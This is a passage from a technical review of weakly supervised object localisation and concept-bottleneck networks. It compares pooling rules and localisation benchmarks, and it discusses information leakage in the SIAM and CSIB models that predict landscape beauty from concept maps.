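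| Change from image A (tree, sky) | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Change from image B (sky, road) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Weight after one step** | **+0.25** | **0** | **−0.25** |

The map of image A is now (0.25, 0), with its high value on the tree, although nobody labelled the tree's position. The sky's value is 0 because sky also occurs in an image without a tree. In this example, further training only widens the gap between tree and road, because the two changes to the sky weight always cancel.

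Now suppose that image B shows nothing but road.

| | Tree | Sky | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from image A (tree, sky) | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Change from image B (road, road) | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| **Weight after one step** | **+0.25** | **+0.25** | **−0.50** |

The map of image A is (0.25, 0.25), so it is as strong on the sky as on the tree. More training does not help, because tree and sky always appear together in equal amounts and so always receive the same change. Although its map is worse, the network classifies the images better than the first version did and has a lower loss. After one step, the probability of "tree" is 0.56 for image A and 0.38 for image B, compared with 0.53 and 0.47 in the first version.

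A third image showing only sky, without the label "tree", would bring the weight of sky down to −0.25 in the same step. The network therefore learns location from contrasts between photographs, so some photographs must show a concept's usual surroundings without the concept. This is another reason it matters that SUN Attributes has thousands of photographs of grass where nobody could play golf. Choe and colleagues state formally when such contrasts are too weak for any threshold on the map to separate an object from its background.

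In real networks, features are not one-hot, and training changes the features as well as the weights. Receptive fields are also so large that a cell over the sky may contain information about the tree below it.

### How the pooling rule shapes the map

With average pooling, a small object must produce very high values in the few cells it covers. Suppose SIAM should give a probability of 0.1 to photographs without trees and 0.9 to photographs with them, which requires means of about −2.2 and 2.2. If every cell without a tree has the value −2.2, then a photograph with a tree in just one of its 121 cells reaches the required mean only if that cell has a value of about 530. Raising many cells a little is much easier, so maps trained with averaging tend to spread. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Seed, Expand and Constrain*, observe that average pooling often overestimates the size of objects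 and that max pooling often underestimates it.

#### Max pooling

Max pooling replaces a map with its highest value. The photograph with the single tree would need only one cell at 2.2, and only the highest cell receives a gradient. Training raises that cell if the concept is present and lowers it if the concept is absent. Zhou and colleagues argue that max pooling leads the network to identify one distinctive part of an object, because low scores elsewhere do not reduce the maximum. Low scores do reduce an average, so with average pooling the network can raise its score by finding every distinctive part.

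Max pooling can also settle on the wrong cell. In the original tree example, all scores start at 0, so the choice of the highest cell is arbitrary. Suppose the sky is chosen in image A and the road in image B. The sky's weight then rises to 0.5 and the road's falls to −0.5, which makes the sky the highest cell in both images. Image A now raises the sky's weight and image B lowers it by slightly more, so the weight shrinks towards 0 but never becomes negative. The tree's weight doesn't change because the tree is never the highest cell.

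A large dataset and random starting weights would usually break such a deadlock, but the early steps can still be slow. Pinheiro and Collobert (2014) report in *From Image-level to Pixel-level Labeling with Convolutional Networks* that max pooling did not train well. At the start, all cells may have similar, wrong scores, and each step corrects only one.

#### Log-sum-exp pooling

Pinheiro and Collobert instead used a smooth compromise called log-sum-exp:

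$$z_c = \frac{1}{r}\log\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} e^{\,r M_c(i,j)}\Big]$$

Each cell receives a gradient proportional to $e^{\,r M_c(i,j)}$, so high-scoring cells receive much more than low-scoring ones, and cells with similar scores receive similar amounts. A very small $r$ makes the pooling rule behave like an average, and a very large $r$ makes it behave like a maximum. Here, $r$ is set to 5.

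#### WILDCAT's pooling

Durand and colleagues use the $k^+$ highest cells and the $k^-$ lowest cells of a map:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{k^+}\sum_{\text{highest } k^+} M_c(i,j) + \frac{\alpha}{k^-}\sum_{\text{lowest } k^-} M_c(i,j)$$

Only the selected cells receive a gradient. With $\alpha = 0$, the rule is max pooling when $k^+ = 1$ and average pooling when $k^+ = n$. The low cells represent evidence against the class. If the class is present, training raises them too, so that no region counts strongly against it. Durand and colleagues suspect that the low cells mainly protect against overfitting, and give these cells less weight, with $\alpha = 0.7$ in their main experiments.

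They also use four maps per class and average them before pooling. An average of four weighted sums is itself a single weighted sum, but they found the separate maps made training easier. The maps sometimes specialised. For example, one responded to a bird's head and another to its legs and tail.

The table below applies the four rules to a map with values 4, 1, 0 and −1. The third column lists the derivative of the pooled score with respect to each cell, which determines how the gradient divides among the cells.

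| Pooling rule | Pooled score | Derivative for each cell | What the map tends to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | The whole object, often with some background |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | One telling part |
| Log-sum-exp, $r = 1$ | 2.69 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | An area between these extremes, depending on $r$ |
| WILDCAT, $k^+ = k^- = 1$, $\alpha = 0.7$ | 3.30 | 1, 0, 0, 0.7 | Telling parts, with more of the object as $k^+$ grows |

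None of these rules uses a cell's position. They all give (4,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,4) the same score, so each still depends on contrasts between images to find the right location. All the rules except averaging give higher scores to maps whose values are concentrated in a few cells, so they score these two maps above (1,1,1,1).

#### Experiments with different rules

In *Object Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization*, Gudi, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2017) directly tested the difference between pointing to an object and covering it. They placed small handwritten digits at random positions on a black background and trained networks only to detect whether the digit was a 3. They measured how well each network could point to a spot on the digit and draw a box around it. Max pooling scored 98.9% for pointing and 69.5% for boxes; average pooling scored 82.3% and 79.1%. Their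 pooling method averages the map over windows of several sizes, takes the highest result for each size and averages those highest results. It scored 95.8% on both tests.

The results on photographs conflict. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues found that averaging located objects slightly better than max pooling, with an error of 43.0% against 45.3% when the network had five guesses. On the Pascal photographs of 2007, Gudi and colleagues found that max pooling did better, with a detection score of 25.9% against 15.6% for averaging. Maps trained with averaging spread well beyond the objects. One likely reason for the disagreement is that ImageNet mostly contains centred objects, as Durand and colleagues note, while Pascal photographs often contain several objects of very different sizes. A map that spreads too far does less harm if the object fills most of the picture. The two groups also used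 different procedures to turn maps into boxes, so the pooling rule may not explain the whole difference.

Compromises between average and max pooling did best in studies that aimed to outline objects. With log-sum-exp, Pinheiro and Collobert classified 56–57% of pixels correctly, averaged over the classes, on three editions of Pascal. Summing all cells, which distributes the gradient as evenly as averaging, gave 48–50%, and max pooling gave 44–46%. Kolesnikov and Lampert ranked the cells from highest to lowest and gave each a slightly smaller weight than the one before, so that the top tenth carried about half of the total weight. They used this rule only for classes in the photograph and used max pooling for absent classes, where even one high cell is a mistake. The combination produced better outlines than either averaging or max pooling for the classes that were present.

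Durand and colleagues' network scored 82.9% at pointing on Pascal photographs, compared with 74.5% for an older method that used max pooling. At outlining, its average overlap with the true regions was 39.2%, compared with 24.9% for another older max-pooling method. Their network was also newer and deeper, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the pooling rule. In a more informative pointing test, they varied only $\alpha$. Localisation was worst when the lowest cells had no weight and best with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.7.

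These experiments involved digits and objects, not properties of landscapes. SIAM averages for all 33 of its concepts, which is probably reasonable for those that fill much of a photograph, such as "ocean" or "clouds", but a poor choice for "wire".

### From a coarse grid to a region of the photograph

Even a map that peaks in the right cell gives only an approximate position. SIAM's 15×15 grid divides a photograph 500 pixels wide into cells about 33 pixels wide. A telegraph wire a few pixels thick can at best activate the cells it crosses.

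To lay a map over the photograph, we upsample the map, enlarging it to the photograph's size, usually by interpolating between neighbouring cells. If one cell has the value 0 and its neighbour has the value 4, the enlarged map rises smoothly from 0 to 4 over the 33 pixels between their centres. The result looks much more detailed than the original grid but contains no new information. If we draw the edge of the region at half of the maximum value, it falls midway between the two centres. If we draw it at 20% of the maximum, it moves outwards by 10 pixels, and nothing in the photograph determines which of these edges is right.

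A finer grid can improve localisation. GoogLeNet, one of the classifiers that Zhou and colleagues adapted, originally ended in a 7×7 grid. They removed some of its late layers to obtain a 14×14 grid and added one new convolutional layer. The five-guess localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, which they attribute to the finer grid, although the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Kolesnikov and Lampert used a 41×41 grid, then enlarged it and adjusted the outlines to follow colour boundaries in the photograph.

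Benchmarks usually require a box, and drawing one from a map requires a threshold. Zhou and colleagues kept all cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Many later methods first rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Every rescaled map has a bright spot, even when the concept is absent, so anyone reading one should also check the concept's predicted probability.

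### Localization results since 2015

The best-known result of Zhou and colleagues comes from ILSVRC 2014, a competition on ImageNet photographs. A network could make five guesses, each consisting of a class and a box. It succeeded if at least one guess had the right class and a box that overlapped the true one by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Their network, trained without boxes, had an error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, which was trained with them.

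These figures make the gap look smaller than it was. The 37.1% came from a special procedure for choosing boxes, which included a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes, while the ordinary procedure gave an error of 42.9%. AlexNet was also an older, weaker network. GoogLeNet itself, trained with boxes, had an error of 26.7%, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results were still far from this.

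The measure also mixes classification mistakes with location mistakes, because a perfect box counts as an error if the class is wrong. The adapted GoogLeNet failed to name the right class in five guesses for 13.2% of the validation photographs, and its total localisation error was 43.0%. It therefore failed to produce a good box for about a third of the photographs whose class it had recognised.

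Researchers then tried to make the maps cover more of each object, for instance by hiding parts of the training images. By 2019, the best reported accuracy with a single guess had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues doubted this progress because the methods had not been tested under the same conditions. Most studies had used some bounding boxes to choose their settings, but the number varied, and many had applied a fixed threshold that suited some methods better than others.

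Choe and colleagues therefore tuned every method on the same number of photographs with known object positions, and scored each at its best threshold. They tested three network designs on ImageNet, the bird dataset and OpenImages. Each entry is a percentage, based on boxes for ImageNet and on pixels for the other two.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blob in the centre of the image | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
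| Class activation mapping | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Small set of labelled positions used for training | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

The five later methods tested on all three datasets had mean scores between 0.5 and 3.7 points below that of plain class activation mapping. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), the conference version of the study, called the reported improvements "illusory", while the longer version says they may overestimate the real advances.

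The blob in the centre uses no information about the image and still scores 50.5, so class activation mapping scores only 14 points higher than a guess. The last row is also relevant to designing concept-supervised networks. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network directly on the photographs that the other methods had used only to choose settings. About five labelled photographs per species were enough to raise the score on birds by 14 points.

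The scores at the best threshold are still optimistic, because finding that threshold requires boxes. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) chose the networks using only class labels and the thresholds using only the images, as someone without boxes would have to do. Localisation was much worse on both ImageNet and the birds. Using automatically generated boxes recovered most of the loss and gave results comparable to those with real boxes.

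*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews methods derived from the technique for convolutional networks, transformers and the large general-purpose models that followed. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports better localisation on ImageNet than three other methods at every threshold tested, though its results still depend on the threshold.

SIAM's maps share the basic weakness of these object maps, and their concepts are often harder to outline than a bird, since it is not obvious where "rugged" begins and ends. Marcos and colleagues concede that the maps, although reasonable, often do not match the photograph's contents well. They blame the lack of position labels and suggest adding some training photographs in which people have outlined the concepts.

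## From concept maps to the final prediction

The second half of SIAM, the function $g$, turns the 33 concept maps into one beauty score. It only multiplies and adds, so a reader can trace any score back to the maps and to the regions within them. It is harder to establish that each map contains only the concept it is named after.

### A template for each concept

For every concept, the network learns a template, which is a grid with one weight for each cell of the map. The network multiplies each cell by the weight in the same position and adds up the products. It then combines the 33 sums linearly:

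$$\hat{s} = b + \sum_c w_c \sum_{i,j} T_c(i,j)\,M_c(i,j)$$

The constant $b$ can absorb the average score of the dataset. From here on, $T_c$ includes $w_c$, since $w_c$ only rescales the template. A template with equal weights everywhere is average pooling, up to a scale factor. Unequal weights let a concept count differently in different parts of the photograph.

In a simple example, each map has two cells, one for the top half of the photograph and one for the bottom half, and $b$ is 3.

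| Concept | Map (top, bottom) | Template (top, bottom) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | −1, 3 | −0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 |
| Metal | −2, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 |

The predicted score is 3 + 1.1 + 1.2 = 5.3.

Marcos and colleagues avoided random starting weights, which might have biased how each concept affects the score. For each concept, the network learns two templates without negative weights, one counting towards beauty and one against it. Both start from a constant value. The weighted difference between the two templates is equivalent to a single template, and Marcos and colleagues found that this procedure gave smoother results.

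After training, "hiking", "rugged", "ocean", "still water" and "ice" (which includes snow) raised the score most consistently. "Metal", "glass", "wire", "transport" and "dry" lowered it. The other concepts had weaker effects, some of which depended on position. Farming, for example, raised the score somewhat when it appeared in the lower half of a photograph and lowered it when it appeared in the top third. Marcos and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps farmland that reaches the top of a picture leaves no room for hills or sky. But few photographs may have farmland there, and the weights would then rest on little evidence.

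Each template also depends on the other 32, because the network learns all 33 at the same time. If "rugged" and "hiking" usually appear in the same photographs, the ratings do not determine how much each concept contributes. A template therefore describes how this network uses a map, and is weaker evidence about what people find beautiful.

### Tracing an error to a concept

Marcos and colleagues framed the eight most influential maps for each photograph, using green for maps that raised the score and magenta for maps that lowered it. Thicker frames marked larger contributions. They did this for the test photographs on which SIAM and the unconstrained network disagreed most.

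The network misidentified a reflection in water as a road in one photograph and the top of a phone booth as a road in another, which lowered both scores. In a third photograph, it misidentified a reflection on a lake as ice, which raised the score. By comparing the photograph with the maps, a reader can see each mistake and tell whether the score is likely to be too high or too low. Because the maps contribute separately to the score, the reader could also subtract the contribution of the misidentified region.

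Checking the maps this way does not explain the errors with the vintage tram and the landfill, because the concepts detected there really are present. To explain them, the reader has to notice that no concept covers the charm of an old tram and that the penalty for dirt is too small to offset the landfill's ruggedness.

A missing concept is an easy explanation for the concept-based network's errors, and it may not account for all of them. In the follow-up, Marcos and colleagues attribute the network's high rating of the wall with graffiti to a missing concept. But the unconstrained network, which did not depend on named concepts, also overrated that photograph, giving it 6.65 when the crowd had given it 2.11. Both networks also misjudged a photograph of a boat, which the crowd had rated 7.17 and the unconstrained network rated 3.66. These two photographs may simply be hard to rate. The tram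 is better evidence for a missing concept, because there the unconstrained network did recognise the added appeal.

### Whether absent concepts contribute nothing

The template step has no constant term. Marcos and colleagues claim that this makes a concept's output "non-zero exclusively if the attribute has been detected". That would be true if the maps of absent concepts contained only zeros, but training pushes them well below 0. In the example above, the photograph in effect gets a higher score for having no metal in it. Metal has a probability of 0.18 but contributes more to the score than farming, which has a probability of 0.73.

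Setting negative values to zero before applying the templates would remove most of this effect, but the paper does not mention such a step. The step could not come before the average pooling, because every mean would then be at least 0 and every concept probability at least 0.5, even though most SUN labels are negative.

The contributions also depend on an arbitrary choice of reference point. Suppose both maps equal −2 in both cells for a typical photograph. We can subtract these values from the maps and adjust the constant so that every prediction stays the same.

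| | Measured from zero | Measured from a typical photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Farming | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Metal | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| **Predicted score** | **5.3** | **5.3** |

Metal now counts against the photograph because the network is less sure than usual that metal is absent, and the frame for metal would change from green to magenta. The second version is probably closer to what readers expect from an explanation.

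### What the concept labels leave free

Marcos and colleagues also say that the explanation contains all the information used to produce the result. The maps do contain all of it, since $g$ receives nothing else, but the concept names may not fully describe what the maps contain. The 33 maps have 121 cells each, or 3,993 values in total, and the concept labels constrain only the mean of each map, and only for SUN photographs.

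To see what escapes the labels, we can split a template into its average weight $\bar{T}_c$ and the deviations from that average:

$$\sum_{i,j} T_c(i,j)\,M_c(i,j) = 121\,\bar{T}_c\,z_c + \sum_{i,j}\big(T_c(i,j)-\bar{T}_c\big)\,M_c(i,j)$$

The first term depends only on the concept's logit $z_c$, while the second depends on how the values are arranged within the map. If we lower the top cell of the farming map in the example by 2 and raise the bottom cell by 2, the mean stays at 1 and the probability stays at 0.73, but the beauty score rises by one point.

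Joint training pushes the maps in this direction. For a ScenicOrNot photograph, the derivative of the beauty loss with respect to a cell is $2(\hat{s}-s)\,T_c(i,j)$. If the predicted score is too low, the gradient pushes values up at the bottom of the farming map and down at the top, whether or not the photograph shows a farm.

The danger is smaller than the figure of 3,993 suggests, however, because the second half computes only one weighted sum from each map, so just 33 numbers affect the score. The concepts with the strongest influence also had the most consistent templates, which probably makes the second term less important for them than for weaker concepts such as farming. This is an inference from the equations, and Marcos and colleagues did not measure how much information about beauty the maps carry in this way.

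The first term can also carry information beyond the concept labels. A label is either 0 or 1, while $z_c$ can take any value, so two photographs that both contain a road can have very different logits.

### Evidence of leakage

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models that pass on one score per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, follows Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, among others, in distinguishing two forms. Both definitions use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. With $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ for the network's representation of it and $Y$ for the answer to the final task, the two forms are

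$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

The representation contains more information than the concept itself does, about the final answer in the first form and about some other concept $j$ in the second.

Leakage can occur even if the concept block is never trained on the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to detect handwritten fours and fives, using a set of digits that contained neither. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The true concept values were always "no", so they couldn't help with this task, but the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability of "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary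 between fours and other digits, so it carries some information about which other digit the image shows.

The same thing happened with meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and defined each concept by which side of a boundary an image fell on. They compared how well the predicted concept probabilities and the true yes-or-no values predicted whether a digit was even.

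| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels reached 99%. An accurate prediction from concept scores is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter for the task.

Training on the final task can make leakage worse. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only the first two. When these two have the same sign, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third, so a network using only the two concepts could be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained network exceeded 90% when the concept loss was weighted at most a tenth as much as the final loss, and did much worse when the concept loss had a large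 weight. SIAM gives the concept loss moderate priority, which should limit leakage but may not prevent it.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a similar effect with real images. They predicted the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays through a bottleneck with a single clinical concept, testing ten concepts in turn. Models trained jointly had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Predictions from the true value of the concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, so the jointly trained scores must have contained much more information than the concept itself. When they trained the concept block first and then froze it, the errors were between 0.56 and 0.76, mostly close to those obtained with the true values. Frozen blocks can leak, as they did with the digits, but in this experiment they leaked far less than jointly trained ones.

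#### Several numbers for one concept

A concept map resembles the representation in a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score and uses the lists for the final prediction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that such richer representations tend to amplify leakage. In a small comparison on a synthetic benchmark, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that the average excess information about the final answer was 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck. This was a single run, so the difference is only suggestive. A SIAM map also has many numbers but only their mean is supervised, so by analogy it should leak more than the mean alone. However, SIAM's second half is much simpler than most classifiers, so it can use less of what a map contains.

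The best evidence on location comes from the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the human-assigned concept labels of individual photographs and correctly identified only 37.5% of the birds. Widely used concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict limit, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label omits.

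Saralajew and colleagues then froze the concept scores of various networks and trained new classifiers to predict the species from them. With an ordinary ResNet-50, these classifiers were 72% accurate. When the researchers restricted the network so that each score came from a small patch of the photograph, accuracy fell to 43%, close to what is possible with the true concept labels. Training jointly with the species labels raised species accuracy again but made the concept scores less accurate.

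Most of the excess information therefore entered because the network had access to much more of the image than the relevant part of the bird. SIAM is also built on a ResNet-50, and a cell of its "road" map can depend on the whole scene around the road. This probably makes its maps prone to the same kind of leakage, but Saralajew and colleagues tested single scores, and none of these studies tested complete maps combined with spatial templates.

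#### Measuring leakage in a landscape network

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is difficult to detect because it does not harm the final predictions. The study proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the predicted ones. If the second predicts the final answer better, the difference indicates leakage. This test would be easy to adapt to SIAM's pooled scores or whole maps, but it requires photographs with both concept and beauty labels. Using a separate dataset made SIAM easier to train, but it means that only the 90 photographs labelled for testing have both, which is too few to fit and compare two predictors of beauty reliably.

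### Ways to reduce leakage

One remedy is to replace each probability with a hard yes or no before passing it on. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes thresholding as the usual method. It defines leakage as any information the probabilities add about the answer once the hard values are known, so hard values cannot leak under this definition.

Hard values can still contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. The 100 random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues had no meaning, yet their yes-or-no values predicted with 78% accuracy whether a digit was even. In the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so the list of labels identifies the species, as Saralajew and colleagues point out. This problem should not affect SIAM, because the SUN workers labelled each photograph separately. But a threshold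 would remove the difference between a distant road and one that fills the picture, which may matter for beauty. It would also block the gradient from the beauty scores, since a step function is flat almost everywhere.

Freezing the concept block prevents the final task from altering the concepts, but it made SIAM's beauty scores much less accurate. Margeloiu and colleagues also recommend training the second half on true concept labels, so that it never learns to rely on peculiarities of the predicted ones. SIAM cannot be trained this way because its rated training photographs have no concept labels.

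A third option is to pass on only the pooled score of each concept. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) predicts the class this way. In SIAM, pooling would remove the second term of the equation above and leave 33 numbers, so the arrangement of values within a map could no longer affect the prediction. The mean could still leak information, and the network would be unable to treat farmland differently at the top and bottom of a photograph.

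#### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is often the wrong aim. If the named concepts do not cover everything the final task depends on, a network restricted to them must be inaccurate. Extra information is then useful as long as it stays separate from the concepts, so that a person can correct a concept without affecting the rest.

He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the species. Another model added 500 unlabelled neurons and an extra loss that penalised wrong answers when the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. It reached 73.3%, detected the concepts almost as well and improved when people corrected its concepts. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, about as many as two leakage-avoiding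 models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is good evidence that the second model used its named concepts in much the same way, but it does not show what the other 500 neurons contributed to a particular prediction. Adding unlabelled maps to SIAM might help with trams and castles, but part of every score would then be unexplained, as with the residual in interpretable basis decomposition. Training with the extra loss would also require concept labels for the rated photographs. Mahinpei and colleagues earlier tried adding a neuron without such a loss, and it did not reliably learn the missing concept.

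### Grouping concepts

The follow-up to SIAM, the Contextual Semantic Interpretable Bottleneck (CSIB), passes on only pooled probabilities. Marcos and colleagues designed it mainly so that the effect of one concept can depend on the others, which it achieves by combining concepts into groups. In SIAM, by contrast, a road adds or subtracts the same amount whether it crosses a mountain pass or an industrial estate.

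With $p_c$ for the probability of concept $c$, the activation of group $k$ is a weighted geometric mean:

$$q_k = \prod_c p_c^{\,G_{kc}}, \qquad G_{kc} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_c G_{kc} = 1$$

A concept with a weight of 0 has no effect on the group. If a group has two concepts with equal weights, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$, while 0.9 and 0.01 give only 0.095. An ordinary average would give 0.65 and 0.455. The geometric mean therefore works like a soft "and", because one clearly absent concept brings the group's activation close to 0. An absent concept has less effect if its weight is low. If the concept with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of only 0.1, the group's activation is 0.57.

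The predicted score starts at 4.43, the average of the training photographs, and adds a contribution from each of the $K$ groups that matter most for the photograph:

$$\hat{s} = 4.43 + \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{top } K} W_k\,q_k$$

An absent group has an activation near 0, so it contributes almost nothing. This brings CSIB much closer than SIAM to the property Marcos and colleagues claimed for the earlier network.

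#### Training the groups

Groups with random weights would combine concepts that rarely occur together, such as "ocean" and "brick", and would almost never be active, so the network would have little to learn from. To avoid this, Marcos and colleagues first train the concepts and freeze them, then use 4,000 steps to find 150 useful groups without using the beauty scores. The loss at this stage favors groups that differ from each other and are active in some photographs but not all. It also favors having at least one active group in every photograph.

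They then train the whole network on both datasets. After each step, they project each group's weights back to non-negative values that add up to 1, which sets many weights to exactly 0. They average the beauty loss over predictions with $K$ from 1 to 8 and with all 150 groups, so users can choose $K$ afterwards.

Only nine of the 150 groups contributed about half a point or more, and these used only 27 concepts. The paper's supplement lists the main concepts and the maximum contribution of each.

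| Main concepts in the group | Points |
|---|---|
| Climbing, natural, rugged scene | +2.29 |
| Vacationing or touring, climbing, diving, swimming, warm, natural | +1.21 |
| Climbing, rock or stone, ice, snow, natural, rugged scene | +0.86 |
| Climbing, ice, snow, cold | +0.52 |
| Diving, swimming, bathing, waves or surf, ocean | +0.50 |
| Constructing or building, wire, metal, rusty, man-made | −0.62 |
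| Driving, transporting things or people, asphalt, glossy, matte | −0.84 |
| Shingles, brick, natural light, man-made | −0.98 |
| Metal, natural light, man-made | −2.14 |

A photograph that activated the first group at 0.9 and the snow and rock group at 0.8 would score 4.43 + 2.06 + 0.69 = 7.18. Most of the groups make sense, and water activities add more to the score when they occur with climbing and natural surroundings. The driving group is odder, since it requires both glossy and matte surfaces. A street can have both, but the two channels may also have come to represent something else about roads.

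#### Accuracy

The table compares CSIB with a ResNet-50 trained directly on the beauty scores. SIAM's results were similar to CSIB's, but on a different split of the photographs.

| Network | Scenicness τ | Scenicness RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 0.645 | 0.940 |
| CSIB, $K = 1$ | 0.580 | 1.111 |
| CSIB, $K = 2$ | 0.603 | 1.037 |
| CSIB, $K = 5$ | 0.609 | 1.018 |

With one group, the score can only lie between 2.29 and 6.72. Average scores are also hard to predict, because the network must pick the most influential group even when several would balance each other. Using more than five groups brought no further improvement. CSIB needed far fewer concepts than SIAM to reach the same accuracy when Marcos and colleagues removed the smallest contributions from both, so its explanations are much shorter. It still detected concepts nearly as well as a network trained only on concepts.

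Before joint training, however, CSIB's $\tau$ was 0.468. As with SIAM, the improvement to 0.609 could come from better detection of concepts in British landscapes or from leakage. Pooling prevents leakage through the spatial arrangement of a map, but the probabilities can still carry information beyond the concepts. In one of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests with artificial data, true concept values predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. Unrestricted scores from a separately trained concept block reached 95.9%, and they still reached 89.5% after a sigmoid limited them to values between 0 and 1.

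The geometric mean may even make small differences between probabilities more important. If a group worth 2 points has two equally weighted concepts and the first has a probability of 0.9, lowering the second from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the score by 0.41 points. Both values mean the second concept is probably absent, and a hard threshold would treat them alike. Marcos and colleagues did not test whether CSIB exploits such differences.

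#### Results on Flickr photographs

Marcos and colleagues also applied both networks to 1.7 million outdoor photographs of Great Britain from Flickr. The photographs have no beauty ratings, so they divided the country into a grid and compared the average prediction in each square with the average ScenicOrNot rating there. On a grid of 50 by 50 squares, $\tau$ was 0.621 for CSIB and 0.624 for the unconstrained network. On a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, it was 0.391 for CSIB and 0.399 for the unconstrained network. CSIB had the lower RMSE on all three grids they tried, for example 0.679 against 0.749 on the coarsest.

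They suggest that the unconstrained network's advantage on ScenicOrNot may partly reflect overfitting to that dataset, and that named concepts prevent this without harming generalisation. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the Flickr photographs in a square show different views from the rated ones, which adds the same noise to both comparisons and can hide a real difference between the networks. CSIB's RMSE may also be lower simply because its predictions stay closer to the average, which produces fewer large errors when the predictions and ratings refer to different photographs.

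## Other ways to tie a channel to a concept

SIAM learns from labels that show only that a concept is somewhere in a photograph. Other methods use outlined regions, sets of example images, written descriptions or the scores of another neural network. These sources differ in how much information they give about the concept's position. The methods also differ in whether the network has to make its final prediction from the named channels alone. If it can bypass them, its concept maps may be good but explain little of what it predicts.

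### Labels for every pixel

If image-level labels locate concepts poorly, the direct remedy is to label the positions. Losch and colleagues did this for street scenes, where the final task is to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or building. Their concept labels come from Broden+, a set of images in which people have marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. From its 377 parts and materials they picked 70 that matter in a street: 11 materials, such as brick and rubber, and 59 parts, such as a car's wheel or a person's leg. In *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, the first version of the work, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) explain that they left out whole objects because a channel for "car" would only move the segmentation task to an earlier layer.

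The bottleneck consists of two 1×1 convolutions side by side, one for the materials and one for the parts, because a pixel can be both rubber and wheel. Within each group the channels compete. If people labelled a cell with part $y$, the loss in that cell is

$$L(i,j) = -\log \frac{e^{M_y(i,j)}}{\sum_c e^{M_c(i,j)}}$$

The fraction is the softmax probability of the correct part. The derivative of the loss with respect to each part's score in a cell is the part's probability minus its label, so at a cell on a wheel, training raises the "wheel" map and lowers the maps of all the other parts. SIAM's loss, by contrast, pushes every cell of a map by the same amount.

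Losch and colleagues also train in two stages. They first keep the original network fixed and train only the bottleneck, for five passes over Broden+. They then freeze the bottleneck and train the later layers for 60 passes over Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training and 500 validation images of streets. Because the bottleneck is frozen, the street-scene labels never alter the concept channels, as in the frozen version of SIAM. The first of the later layers needs new weights because it now receives 70 channels instead of hundreds or thousands.

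#### Early, middle or late

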